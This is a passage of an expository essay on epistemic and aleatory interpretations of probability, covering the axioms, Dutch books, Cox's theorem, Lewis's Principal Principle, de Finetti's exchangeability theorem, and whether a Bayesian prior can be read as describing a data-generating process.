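# Epistemic and aleatory readings of probability, and whether a prior can be read as a model of how parameters are generated

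## What are the two readings of probability, and why does one calculus fit both?

Statisticians and philosophers use the word probability in two main senses. On the aleatory reading (from *alea*, Latin for a die), a probability, also called a chance, is a feature of some process in the world, such as how often a coin lands heads over many tosses. On the epistemic reading, a probability is a degree of belief, either the one a person holds or the one the evidence supports. The probability that a radium atom decays within a year, roughly 0.0004, looks like a chance because it would be the same if nobody had ever thought about radium. The probability that the accused in a murder trial is guilty looks epistemic because the accused either did it or did not, and the only thing in doubt is how far the evidence settles the matter.

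The distinction matters in Bayesian statistics, where analysts assign probabilities to unknown quantities before seeing the data and revise them afterwards. The initial probabilities usually look like statements of belief, while the rest of the model usually describes chances. The statistician Christian Hennig has proposed that one can read the initial probabilities, too, as an idealised description of a process in the world, and his fellow statistician Andrew Gelman holds similar views. Whether this reading can work depends on what each kind of probability is and on how much follows from the mathematics they share.

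### The axioms

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory its standard form in 1933. Take a set Ω that contains every possible outcome of some situation, and call its subsets events. For one throw of a die, Ω = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and "even" is the event {2, 4, 6}. A probability function P gives each event a number, subject to three axioms:

1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A. No probability is negative.
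2. P(Ω) = 1. One of the possible outcomes is certain to occur.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both occur. Probabilities of mutually exclusive events add.

Kolmogorov's full theory extends the third axiom to infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events, a condition with the name countable additivity. A definition completes the machinery. The conditional probability of A given B is

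P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) > 0.

For the die, the probability of a 1 given an odd number is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

The axioms let us calculate many probabilities from a few, but apart from the 1 for certainty and the 0 for impossibility, those first few have to come from elsewhere. Nor do the axioms determine what P measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of length, mass and volume, which also satisfy the axioms once the total is scaled to 1. If a metre rod is painted in several colours, the share of its length in each colour obeys all three axioms, as does any share of a fixed whole. This makes it less surprising that chance and belief both satisfy the axioms, and it is a reason for caution about inferring from the shared calculus that the two are fundamentally the same thing.

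### Chance as frequency and as tendency

A chance has to belong to something, which the philosopher of science Ian Hacking called a chance setup. His chapter *The chance set-up* (2016, first published in 1965) defines it as a device or part of the world on which someone could run trials, each with one result from a class of possible results. Examples are a coin with a tossing device, a stretch of highway if each day counts as a trial and the result is an accident or none, and a pair of mice if each mating counts as a trial.

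The frequency interpretation identifies the probability of a result with how often the setup produces it. If only actual trials count, a coin tossed only once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, and no coin tossed an odd number of times in total can be fair. The mathematician Richard von Mises therefore used infinite sequences of results, which he called collectives. In a collective, the relative frequency of each result must converge to a limit, which is the probability of that result. The limit must also stay the same in any subsequence picked out by a rule that uses only earlier results, such as "look only at tosses that follow two heads". This second condition captures randomness, in the sense that no betting system of this sort can improve a gambler's odds.

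Nobody has observed a collective. Hennig (2020), in *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis*, stresses that any finite run of results is compatible with any limit, and that von Mises and his predecessor John Venn both acknowledged that they were idealising. Von Mises also accepted a consequence that many readers find hard to accept. Because only the collective has a probability, the phrase "probability of death" "has no meaning at all for us" when it refers to one particular person.

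Propensity theories try to restore probabilities for single events. Karl Popper proposed in the 1950s that a probability is a tendency of an experimental arrangement to produce certain results, and that this tendency exists whether or not anyone repeats the experiment. The philosopher Donald Gillies later distinguished two versions. For a fair die, a long-run theory posits a very strong tendency to show a three in about one sixth of a long series of throws, while a single-case theory posits a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to show a three on this throw. Gillies favours the long-run version and objects that claims about single-case propensities are untestable. Propensity theories allow claims that frequency theories do not, but a propensity is no easier to measure than a limiting frequency, because the evidence for either is a finite record of results.

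### Probability as belief

Epistemic probability does not require repeated trials. Its personal or subjective form goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who tied belief to betting. Your probability for an event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived such probabilities from a person's preferences among options, which need not be explicit bets. On this view, two people with the same information can hold different probabilities without either being mistaken.

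Others have wanted the evidence to determine the probability. John Maynard Keynes treated probability as an extension of logic, a relation between evidence and a proposition, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the physicist Edwin Jaynes built statistical methods on related ideas. This approach has difficulty assigning probabilities when there is little evidence. The traditional answer is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to alternatives when there is no reason to favor any of them. The principle can give conflicting answers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Indifference about side length gives probability 1/2 that a cube's side is under half a foot. The same cubes have faces under a quarter of a square foot and volumes under an eighth of a cubic foot, so indifference about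 face area gives them probability 1/4, and indifference about volume gives 1/8. Jeffreys and Jaynes looked for rules that give the same answer however one describes the problem. Such rules exist for many cases, but there is still no general agreement on which to use.

### Why each kind obeys the rules

Frequencies obey the probability calculus because of simple arithmetic. In n trials, the count of any result is at least zero, some outcome in Ω occurs every time, and if A and B never occur together, the count of "A or B" is the count of A plus the count of B. Dividing these counts by n gives the three axioms. The conditional probability of A given B is the frequency of A among the trials in which B occurred. All of this also holds for limiting frequencies, as long as the limits exist.

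Limiting frequencies do not always satisfy countable additivity, one of Kolmogorov's axioms, even though they seem like the most natural interpretation of his theory. Suppose a process produces 1, 2, 3 and so on, each number once. Each number has a limiting frequency of 0, so these frequencies add up to 0, but the limiting frequency of getting some number is 1.

The case for applying the calculus to propensities is weaker still. Gillies postulates that propensities follow the axioms, then tests the resulting model against whatever repetitions are available. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 1985 that propensities cannot follow the axioms, because the calculus always lets us reverse a conditional probability and propensities cannot always be reversed. A sick patient may have a tendency to test positive, but a positive test has no tendency to have come from a sick patient. Humphreys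 (1998), in the encyclopedia article *Probability, interpretations of*, went further and doubted that one theory fits every reading. On this view, each approach has its own subject matter, whose structure determines the appropriate calculus.

The standard argument that personal beliefs should obey the probability axioms is that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone whose beliefs break them. Suppose a person sets prices for three bets that each pay 1 if they win: 0.40 for Smith winning an election, 0.30 for Jones winning, and 0.60 for either of them winning. These prices break the third axiom, because the combined bet should cost 0.70. A bookmaker can buy the combined bet from this person for 0.60 and sell them the two separate bets for 0.70. If Smith or Jones wins, the bookmaker collects 1 and pays out 1. If a third candidate wins, none of the bets pays. The bookmaker keeps 0.10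 in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and Ramsey and de Finetti considered beliefs incoherent if they left a person open to one. The argument also needs the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose prices obey the axioms. John Kemeny proved this in 1955.

I find it natural to accept this as a result about prices.

The step from prices to beliefs is less secure, because the argument assumes that each event has exactly one fair price for each person. A person may refuse to bet at all, or may buy at one price and sell only at a higher one. De Finetti, the argument's best-known defender, also rejected countable additivity, although a version of the argument with infinitely many bets supports it.

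In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox took a different route, starting from reasoning in general. He tried to show that the probability calculus follows from "two quite primitive notions" about belief, neither of which involves frequencies. *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, by Halpern, states the two assumptions exactly, using the real number Bel(V | U) for the degree of belief in V given U.

- The belief in not-V given U depends only on the belief in V given U, through some function S.
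- The belief in "V and W" given U depends only on the belief in W given both V and U and the belief in V given U, through some function F.

Ordinary probability is the case where S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy. Cox's theorem, as usually described, is that the numbers in any such system of belief can be rescaled to give a probability function. The main step of the proof concerns the belief that three claims are all true. It can be calculated by grouping the claims in two ways, and both must give the same number, so F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). Cox showed that a sufficiently smooth function with this property must be multiplication, up to a change of scale.

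Halpern, a computer scientist, found that the two-orders argument covers only numbers x, y and z that occur as degrees of belief in the domain under study. A finite domain has finitely many such numbers, and F need not satisfy its equation between them. Halpern built a finite example with a smooth F that satisfies both assumptions, but that no change of scale turns into a probability. One repair to the theorem requires degrees of belief to be packed densely between 0 and 1, which no single finite domain allows. Another works for finite domains but needs stronger assumptions: the equation for F must hold for all numbers between 0 and 1, and S must satisfy two equations over the same range. The first requires that negating a claim twice restores the original degree of belief, and the second is a more complicated condition on how S behaves with ratios of beliefs. Halpern finds neither the density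 requirement nor this last condition natural.

Jaynes based an approach to statistics on Cox's result. His draft chapter *The Quantitative Rules* (1994) deduces the rules of probability by requiring that real numbers represent plausibility, that these numbers agree qualitatively with common sense, and that the reasoning is consistent. Van Horn's *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) avoids the disputed assumptions. Its proof has four requirements, each of which preserves a property of classical logic. For instance, adding irrelevant information to the premises must not change the plausibility of a conclusion. It derives the rules of probability without assuming that plausibilities are numbers, at least for finite problems in which propositions express all the background information.

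The arguments that rational belief must obey the probability calculus are respectable, but each has a premise that somebody rejects. Glenn Shafer, who developed a rival theory of belief, denies that a single real number can represent a degree of belief. He also denies that the degree of belief in a claim fixes the degree of belief in its negation. Mark Colyvan objects to the arguments' reliance on classical logic, in which every proposition is either true or false. Reid's *Distributions for Parameters* reports the statistician Joseph Lang's view that only aleatory probability satisfies Kolmogorov's axioms.

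### One theorem, two coins

In a statistical model, a parameter θ is an unknown quantity that determines the probability distribution of the data. The sampling model gives the probability of data y for each value of θ. The same expression, treated as a function of θ with y fixed, is the likelihood. The prior is a distribution over θ before the data are observed, and the posterior is the distribution over θ given the data.

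Bayes' theorem connects them, and it takes two lines to derive. By the definition of conditional probability, P(θ and y) equals P(θ | y) P(y), and it also equals P(y | θ) P(θ). Set the two equal and divide by P(y):

P(θ | y) = P(y | θ) P(θ) / P(y).

The denominator in Bayes' theorem is the sum of P(y | θ) P(θ) over all values of θ, or an integral if θ is continuous. Since the derivation uses only the definition of conditional probability and the axioms, the theorem holds for anything that satisfies them.

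Suppose half the coins in a bag are fair and half are biased, landing heads with chance 0.8. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it three times, and gets three heads. Here θ is the kind of coin. The chance of three heads is 0.8³ = 0.512 for a biased coin and 0.5³ = 0.125 for a fair one. The prior is one half for each kind, so the halves cancel, and the posterior probability that the coin is biased is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125), or about 0.80.

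Every number in this calculation is a frequency. If someone repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times, putting the coin back each time, they would draw a biased coin about 5,000 times and get three heads in about 2,560 of those. They would draw a fair coin the other 5,000 or so times and get three heads in about 625. The coin would therefore be biased in about 2,560 of the 3,185 cases with three heads, or 80 per cent. Someone could also check the prior by testing every coin in the bag.

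In the other case there is no bag. Someone is told that a coin of unknown origin is one of the same two kinds, and judges the two equally likely. After three heads in three tosses, the arithmetic again gives 0.80, but this is now a degree of belief, so this person should regard 80 pence as a fair price for a bet that pays a pound if the coin is biased. Someone more sceptical about trick coins might start with a probability of 0.1 for bias, and the same three heads would raise it to 0.0512 / 0.1637, or about 0.31. There is no bag whose contents could show which of them started with the right probability. The probabilities of heads, 0.8 and 0.5, still look like chances, so the calculation seems to combine beliefs and chances in one formula. Whether that is legitimate, perhaps through David Lewis's Principal Principle (a rule for matching beliefs to known chances), is disputed.

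### Interpretation and method

Hennig argues for separating interpretations of probability, which are accounts of what a probability measures, from methods of inference, which are ways of getting from data to conclusions. People often conflate the two when they sort statisticians into frequentists, who use tests and confidence intervals, and Bayesians, who use Bayes' theorem. The bag of coins is an application of Bayes' theorem in which every probability is aleatory, and a strict frequentist has no reason to object to it.

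Significance tests and confidence intervals follow a different logic, which Hennig calls compatibility. A test of the hypothesis that the coin is fair calculates how probable a result at least as extreme as three heads would be if the coin were fair. That probability is 0.125, above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the test does not reject fairness. The data are also compatible with the 0.8 coin. The test gives neither hypothesis a probability, and support for one does not reduce support for the other, whereas in Bayes' theorem their probabilities must sum to 1. Mayo and the statistician David Cox (2010) explain that the probability in a test describes how often the procedure would reject a true hypothesis in a hypothetical long run of repeated sampling. Similarly, 95 per cent confidence intervals contain the true parameter value in 95 per cent of repetitions. Reid compares this figure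 to a warranty from the statistician that covers the procedure and not the particular interval.

These methods were developed under the aleatory reading, but their logic also applies to purely epistemic probabilities. Suppose that the person at the table, still evenly divided between the two kinds of coin, tosses the coin ten times and gets ten tails. Bayes' theorem moves more than 99.9 per cent of the belief to the fair coin, because the only alternative considered is a coin that favours heads. Yet under the person's initial probabilities, ten tails in a row had a chance of only about 1 in 2,000. That is a good reason to suspect a third kind of coin, and it comes from checking whether the result is compatible with the person's initial beliefs.

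## How can a degree of belief be tied to a chance?

The calculation for the coin of unknown origin combined a degree of belief, the one half for bias, with a chance, the 0.8 for heads. This assumes that anyone sure the coin was biased would believe to degree 0.8 that the next toss would be heads. Few people would dispute this, but it does not follow from the probability axioms. Someone can obey every axiom while being certain that the chance of heads is 0.8 and believing in heads only to degree 0.3.

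There are two main proposals for tying degrees of belief to chances. The philosopher David Lewis accepted both and connected them with a rule called the Principal Principle. Bruno de Finetti held that there are no chances in the world, but proved that people whose beliefs have a certain symmetry will reason as if chances existed.

### The Principal Principle

Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* starts with questions about a coin that someone will toss at noon. If you are sure that its chance of heads is 50 per cent and know nothing else that matters, Lewis answers that you should believe in heads to degree 50 per cent. Now suppose you learn that the coin's weight is off-centre, that it landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and that coins just like it land heads about 90 per cent of the time. This would make most people doubt that the chance is 50 per cent. But if you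 somehow remain sure of it, your belief in heads should stay at 50 per cent, because this evidence bears on the toss only through the chance. Finally, suppose it is afternoon and a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads. You should then be close to certain of heads, even if you are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50 per cent.

Lewis calls the record of earlier tosses admissible evidence and the witness's report inadmissible. The Principal Principle is then

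C(A | X and E) = x.

Here A is an outcome, X is the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and E is any other evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at t. C stands for the degrees of belief a reasonable person could have before learning anything. So if you take the chance of an outcome to be x, your degree of belief in it should be x, unless you have evidence about the outcome that isn't just evidence about its chance.

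The principle depends heavily on which evidence is admissible. Lewis points out that it would be empty if no evidence were admissible and inconsistent if all evidence were. He doesn't define admissibility, but he names two kinds of information that are generally admissible: facts about history up to time t, and facts about how chances depend on history, such as that any coin of a certain build is fair. Facts about later chances can be inadmissible. In one of his examples, you enter a labyrinth at 11:00 and choose each turn by tossing a coin, and your chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42 per cent. If you learned at 11:00 that this chance would have dropped to 26 per cent by 11:30, you would know that your first half hour would go badly, and 42 per cent would no longer be the right degree of belief. The restriction rarely matters for ordinary data, which don't include information from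 the future.

People are seldom sure what a chance is. In that case, the principle and the axioms together give a weighted average: multiply each possible chance by your degree of belief that it is the actual one, and add up the results. Lewis imagines someone who believes to degree 27 per cent that a coin's chance of heads is 50 per cent, to degree 22 per cent that it is 35 per cent, and to degree 51 per cent that it is 80 per cent. This person should believe in heads to degree

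(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62.

The person is certain that the chance of heads is not 0.62, because none of the three hypotheses gives that value. The 0.62 is purely a degree of belief, even though it was calculated using chances.

The principle also fixes the likelihoods in Bayes' theorem, because it sets the degree of belief in the data given a hypothesis equal to the chance of the data under that hypothesis. Two people can therefore have different priors about the coin of unknown origin, but they must agree that three heads in three tosses favour the 0.8 coin over the fair one by about four to one. After those tosses, the person who began evenly divided should raise their belief in heads on the next toss from 0.65 to about 0.74, and the sceptic who gave the 0.8 coin a probability of 0.1 should go from 0.53 to about 0.59. Lewis leaves the prior to "the vagaries of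 initial credence and previous evidence", where credence is his word for degree of belief.

Lewis offers his answers about the coin as evidence for the principle and hopes readers will find them obviously right, whereas the betting argument for the axioms is a proof. He leaves open what chances are, but he derives that they must obey the probability calculus if the principle holds, because conditioning one probability function always yields another. Propensity theorists had simply postulated that chances obey the calculus.

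The 27, 22 and 51 per cent are one person's beliefs about one coin. Lewis does not suppose that anyone took the coin from a stock with those proportions, and the principle does not concern where the coin came from. If there was a draw, however, the principle applies to it. Someone who knows that half the coins in a bag are biased, and that another person drew one at random, should believe to degree one half that the drawn coin is biased, because that was the chance just before the draw. After the draw, the chance that this coin is biased is either 0 or 1, since Lewis holds that the past is no longer a matter of chance. So if a parameter's value was settled before the analysis began, there is no spread of present chances for a prior to describe, though the prior can match an earlier chance if there was one.

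### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

De Finetti could not use a rule that matches beliefs to chances, because he denied that chances exist. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, recalls that de Finetti classed belief in objective probability with belief in phlogiston, fairies and witches. But some probabilities, such as that of radioactive decay, look entirely objective, a problem Donald Gillies describes in the chapter *The subjective theory*. Frank Ramsey responded by allowing two concepts of probability. De Finetti tried to explain the appearance of objectivity using degrees of belief alone, and set out the argument in *La prévision* (1937).

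It starts from a judgement about order. A person regards a series of observations as exchangeable if rearranging them makes no difference to their joint probability. For three tosses of a coin, heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are then equally probable, but two heads need not be as probable as one. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if the same holds for every rearrangement of finitely many of its members. Fortini and Petrone (2024) stress in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that de Finetti meant exchangeability to describe a person's information, not a physical property of the sequence.

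Exchangeability is weaker than independence, and this allows learning. If a person's probabilities make the tosses independent, seeing a hundred heads in a row does not change their expectation for the next toss. If their probabilities make the tosses exchangeable but not independent, they can expect more heads after seeing many, because each toss is evidence about the others even though it does not influence them.

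Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. De Finetti's representation theorem is that, for anyone who regards an infinite sequence of ones and zeros as exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that

P(a given sequence with k ones in n) = ∫ θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k) dμ(θ),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The expression θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k) is the probability of the sequence if every result is a one with chance θ, independently of the others. The integral averages this over possible values of θ, with weights given by μ. Somebody who believed that a chance θ had been drawn at random from μ, and that a coin with this chance was then tossed n times, would do exactly the same calculation. In this sense the exchangeable person reasons as if there were a parameter with a prior.

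A finite case shows where θ comes from. Suppose you regard 1,000 results as exchangeable and know only that 600 of them are ones. You consider every arrangement of the 600 ones equally probable, so the first three results are like three draws without replacement from a box of 600 ones and 400 zeros. The probability that all three are ones is

(600/1000) × (599/999) × (598/998) ≈ 0.2156,

which is almost the 0.216 that three independent tosses with chance 0.6 would give. The longer the sequence, the smaller the discrepancy. If you do not know the total, you spread your belief over the possible totals. As the length of the sequence goes to infinity, the proportion of ones becomes θ and your distribution over that proportion becomes μ.

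The theorem requires an infinite sequence, or at least a finite one that can be extended. If we draw twice without replacement from a box that holds a single one and a single zero, the two orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But no μ fits them. Because two ones are impossible, μ would have to put all its weight on θ = 0, and then a one could never occur. For long finite sequences the formula holds approximately, and *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) notes that mathematicians can bound the error.

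When μ is uniform, the integral equals k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!. The probability that the next result is a one is the integral for k+1 ones in n+1 results divided by the integral for k ones in n results. This equals (k+1)/(n+2), a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in 1774 and that is now called the rule of succession. After three heads in three tosses, it gives a probability of 4/5 that the next toss is heads.

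The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has pointed out that someone with exchangeable beliefs reasons as if each result were an independent chance event, and as if they had aligned their beliefs with those chances as Lewis's Principal Principle demands. Philip Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives the example of students taking an exam. If you regard the students as exchangeable and then learn that the long-run proportion who fail is p, your probability that one of them, Karl, will fail should be p. You need no separate principle to reach this. But if you find out that Karl has attended no lectures, you no longer regard him as exchangeable with the others, and your probability for him need not be p. Special information about one case has much the same effect here as inadmissible evidence does for Lewis.

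### "As if" a parameter had been drawn

The theorem does not imply that any process drew θ from μ. Three situations that call for the same probabilities show why.

In the first case, a bag holds coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. A random process produced θ, and μ describes how the chances of heads are distributed among the coins in the bag.

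Someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn of white and black balls in unknown proportion, notes its colour and puts it back. If you consider every proportion equally probable, your probabilities for the colours are the same as for the coin. But Fortini and Petrone, who discuss such an urn, remark that its composition "is not sampled, it is given although unknown". There is a true θ, but the urn may be the only one of its kind, and it need not have been chosen at random from a set of urns.

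The third case is George Pólya's urn, which *Redesigning quantum theory* cites as a process that is exchangeable without being independent. In its simplest version, the urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The probability of white, white, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the other two orders have the same probability. A uniform μ also gives 1/12, the integral of θ²(1−θ) from 0 to 1, and it agrees with the urn on all longer sequences. But nothing in the urn at the start corresponds to θ, because both the composition and the chance of white change with every draw.

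So we cannot use the theorem to determine whether θ was drawn at random, existed without being drawn, or did not exist at all, because the same beliefs about sequences, with the same μ, are compatible with all three.

### What θ and μ stand for

De Finetti approved of this, because he held that probabilities belong to observable events. On his view, as Fortini and Petrone put it, a parameter is an intermediate step between past observations and predictions. They warn that the usual textbook phrasing, in which the data come from a distribution drawn from the prior, can misleadingly suggest that there is one true distribution. If μ needs a meaning, a follower of de Finetti can interpret it in terms of observables. *Predictive distributions that mimic frequencies over a restricted subdomain (expanded preprint version)* (2019) describes μ as a person's initial opinion about the relative frequency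 of successes in an arbitrarily long run of similar events.

Others think exchangeability commits people to more than de Finetti admitted. According to Hennig (2020), in *Frequentism-as-model*, Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms have argued that anyone who believes in exchangeability must also believe that limiting relative frequencies exist. In *Grades of Inductive Skepticism*, Skyrms (2014) uses the argument to reply to David Hume, who doubted that experience gives any reason to expect the future to resemble the past. Someone whose beliefs are exchangeable must believe with probability 1 that the frequency of ones will converge to a limit and that their predictions will converge to the same limit. On this argument, they cannot be a sceptic about induction, even if they deny that chances exist.

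This seems right, but the argument needs countable additivity, which de Finetti rejected, and infinite sequences, which he doubted were part of the world. A finite version is hard for him to reject. Someone with a uniform μ should expect the frequency of heads in the first 10,000 tosses to differ from the frequency in the next 10,000 by only about half a percentage point. That is a firm opinion about observable events, and it amounts to a belief in stable frequencies.

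The other qualification is that the commitment is a fact about the believer, as Skyrms shows with the example of a dogmatist who is convinced that a coin favours heads. The dogmatist spreads their belief evenly over chances of heads from 1/2 to 1. If the true chance is 1/4, they will never find it, because their prior gives no probability to the region around it. They are nevertheless certain that they will learn the true chance. The theorem guarantees that people with exchangeable beliefs expect to converge on the truth, but not that they will.

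On another reading, μ measures real beliefs but θ is neither a chance nor a frequency. This reading responds to an old worry about probabilities of probabilities. For Lewis these are harmless, because they are degrees of belief about chances. But if all probability is belief, a prior over θ may become a belief about one's own belief, which is redundant at best. *'Plausibilities of plausibilities'* (Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk, 2007) avoids this problem with what it calls circumstances. In its example, one of four people has tossed a coin. Cecily is a magician who always gets heads, Algernon uses a double-headed coin, Gwendolen has no special skill, and we know nothing about Jack. The probability of heads is 1 if Cecily or Algernon tossed the coin and 1/2 if Gwendolen or Jack did. We can therefore group the four possibilities by the probability they give to heads and label the groups θ =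 1 and θ = 1/2. If all four people are equally likely to have tossed the coin, each group has probability 1/2 and the probability of heads is 3/4.

An apparent probability of a probability is then an ordinary probability about who tossed the coin, and θ is a label. The 1/2 for Gwendolen might be taken for a chance, but the 1/2 for Jack reflects only our ignorance about him. One value of a parameter can thus cover both cases where the number describes the world and cases where it describes a lack of information, so it would be odd to ask what process generated the value.

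### Exchangeability cannot be unlearned

Hennig has an objection that applies however one reads θ and μ. Suppose a process produces 50 ones, then 50 zeros, then 50 ones, then 23 zeros. Nearly everyone would now expect another zero. But a person who began with exchangeable beliefs and updates them by Bayes' theorem can take account only of the totals, which are 100 ones in 173 results. With a uniform μ, the rule of succession makes the probability that the next result is a one

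(100 + 1) / (173 + 2) = 101/175 ≈ 0.58.

The person still thinks a one is more likely than a zero, and would think so to the same degree if the 173 results had come in a jumbled order. Hennig goes slightly too far in complaining that exchangeability does not allow a zero to be more likely now than in the middle of a run of ones. With the uniform μ, the probability of a zero was about 0.40 halfway through the second run of ones and is about 0.42 at the end. But the rise comes entirely from the extra zeros in the count, not from the runs.

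More data cannot lead the person to abandon exchangeability, because it was built into their joint probabilities at the start and conditioning cannot remove it. A statistician who uses tests can detect the problem. If 100 ones and 73 zeros came in random order, one would expect about 85 unbroken runs, but there are 4, so the runs test would reject the assumption of independent, identical trials. Hennig thinks that all statisticians have to ignore some differences and dependencies to learn anything, and that subjectivists who accuse frequentists of unrealistic assumptions have the same problem themselves. He is not trying to show that exchangeability is useless.

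The natural reply is that nobody should be completely certain of exchangeability. Wolfgang Schwarz describes a reasonable person's beliefs about an unfamiliar sequence as a mixture of the possibilities that it comes from a stable chance process, a deterministic rule, or a Markov process, in which the chance of each result depends on the one before it.

In Hennig's example, a mixture of the exchangeable hypothesis and a Markov hypothesis works well. The Markov hypothesis has one unknown chance that a one follows a one and another that a zero follows a zero, both with uniform priors, and the first result is equally likely to be a one or a zero. In the sequence, 72 zeros have a successor, and 71 of those successors are zeros, so the Markov hypothesis gives a probability of only 2/74, or about 0.03, that the next result is a one. It also makes the observed sequence more than 10^42 times as probable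 as the exchangeable hypothesis does. Someone who initially gave the Markov hypothesis a probability of one in a billion would now be almost certain of it. For sequences without a striking pattern, the same person's predictions would hardly differ from those of someone who was certain of exchangeability.

The mixture is a problem for de Finetti in particular. As Schwarz argues, a mixture of this kind is not exchangeable and has none of the weaker symmetries for which mathematicians have proved similar theorems. Without the symmetry it requires, the theorem cannot extract θ and μ from beliefs about observable events, as it was supposed to. Someone who accepts chances does not have this problem, because they can spread belief over several hypotheses about how the chances behave, including Markov ones, and apply the Principal Principle to each.

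De Finetti had a partial answer. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), he did not think rationality requires exchangeability, and he studied a weaker condition, partial exchangeability, for cases in which only some rearrangements leave the probabilities unchanged. David Freedman later proved a version of the theorem for Markov chains, in which people whose probabilities depend only on the first result and the number of each kind of transition reason as if a Markov process with unknown chances had produced the data. But a person still has to choose one of these symmetries beforehand, and is then as stuck with it as the original believer was with exchangeability.

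The other drawback affects everybody, because a mixture can give weight only to patterns that somebody included in it. Suppose that the fourth block in Hennig's sequence also reaches 50 zeros. Anyone who has noticed the blocks will now expect a one. Under the Markov hypothesis, block length makes no difference, and the probability of a one is 2/101, or about 0.02. Adding a hypothesis with blocks of fixed length would fix this, but only for someone who had given it some probability in advance, since Bayes' theorem never raises a probability from zero. There are endlessly many other patterns, so no one can list them all. A person surprised by a pattern they left out can sensibly write down a new model, but doing so is not an application of Bayes' theorem to the beliefs they started with.

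## Is it legitimate to use both readings in one application of Bayes' theorem?

To reach a probability of 0.80 for the coin of unknown origin, someone multiplied a prior of one half, which was their own belief, by 0.512, the chance that a biased coin lands heads three times in a row. Many applied Bayesian analyses have this form, and some statisticians think the form itself is a mistake. Their argument has five steps:

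1. The prior is somebody's degree of belief in each value of the parameter.
2. The sampling model describes the chances with which a process in the world produces data.
3. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two.
4. The product of a belief and a chance has no clear meaning.
5. The posterior is this product after rescaling, so it has no clear meaning either.

People mixed the two readings before anyone objected to it. According to Hennig, nobody explicitly distinguished the two kinds of probability until about 1840, more than a century after Jacob Bernoulli's first systematic treatment of probability. Thomas Bayes's paper seems to allude to both. Laplace defined probability as a matter of knowledge, but treated measurement errors much as a frequentist would.

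Hennig accepts that a statistician can use frequencies to analyse a drug trial and degrees of belief to judge whether an accused person is guilty. He objects when the kind of probability is unclear within a single analysis, because the results are then unclear too. He makes this criticism of Gelman and Shalizi's *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013), which treats the sampling model as a description of a process in the world and tests it against data. Hennig reports that Gelman and Shalizi also let the prior encode knowledge or a subjective degree of belief, and he finds it "hard to justify using" the two kinds of probability "in the same calculus".

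### What Gelman and Shalizi say about the prior

In their main argument, Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as one of the model's assumptions, which need not represent anyone's personal belief. Their reason is that most statisticians do not think their model is exactly true for any parameter values. These statisticians' actual degree of belief in the whole range of values is therefore 0, whereas a prior over that range must add up to 1.

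They don't regard the sampling model as a plain statement of chances either. Some parameters refer to something definite, such as the number of rats in Baltimore. Others mainly reflect a choice of mathematical form, such as the number that sets how often a model of measurement noise produces extreme errors. The prior and the sampling model are both compromises between scientific knowledge, mathematical convenience and ease of computation.

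Gelman and Shalizi describe the prior as "more like a regularization device", by which they mean something that stops estimates from following the data too closely. Suppose a study of a training course finds that it raises test scores by 10 points, with a standard error of 5. A normal prior for the true effect, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, gives a posterior mean of 5 points. A statistician who has no use for priors can get the same answer by looking for the effect b that minimises

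(10 − b)²/25 + b²/25,

where the first term penalises disagreement with the data and the second penalises large effects. The minimum is again at b = 5. Such an estimate is less sensitive to the data and more stable from one study to the next, which can be a net gain.

In what Gelman and Hennig call falsificationist Bayes, researchers test a model by simulating new data sets from the fitted model and comparing them with the real one. In a study of American voting, Gelman's group first assumed that richer people were more likely to vote Republican by the same amount in every state, with states differing only in their overall leaning. When they graphed the results, the fitted curves did not match the survey data. The gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut, so they expanded the model to allow for this. They never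 calculated a probability that either model was true. Since the simulations use the prior and the sampling model together, a mismatch counts against the combination.

Gelman and Shalizi therefore reject step 1 of the argument, but the meaning of the posterior is still a problem. For the training course, the posterior probability that the effect is positive is about 0.92. If the prior was only a penalty on large estimates, this 0.92 is neither a belief nor a frequency. Hennig argues more generally that when people choose a prior only because the resulting method performs well, their posterior probabilities cannot be interpreted, "as the posterior inherits meaning from the prior".

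### The multiplication itself

Multiplying unlike quantities can give a meaningful result, as when a speed times a duration gives a distance. An objection to step 4 must therefore be more specific, and people often confuse three possible objections. The arithmetic might be invalid. The result might be ambiguous, so that nobody can say what it is a probability of. Or the result might be poorly calibrated, which means that things given a probability of 0.80 do not turn out to be true about 80 per cent of the time.

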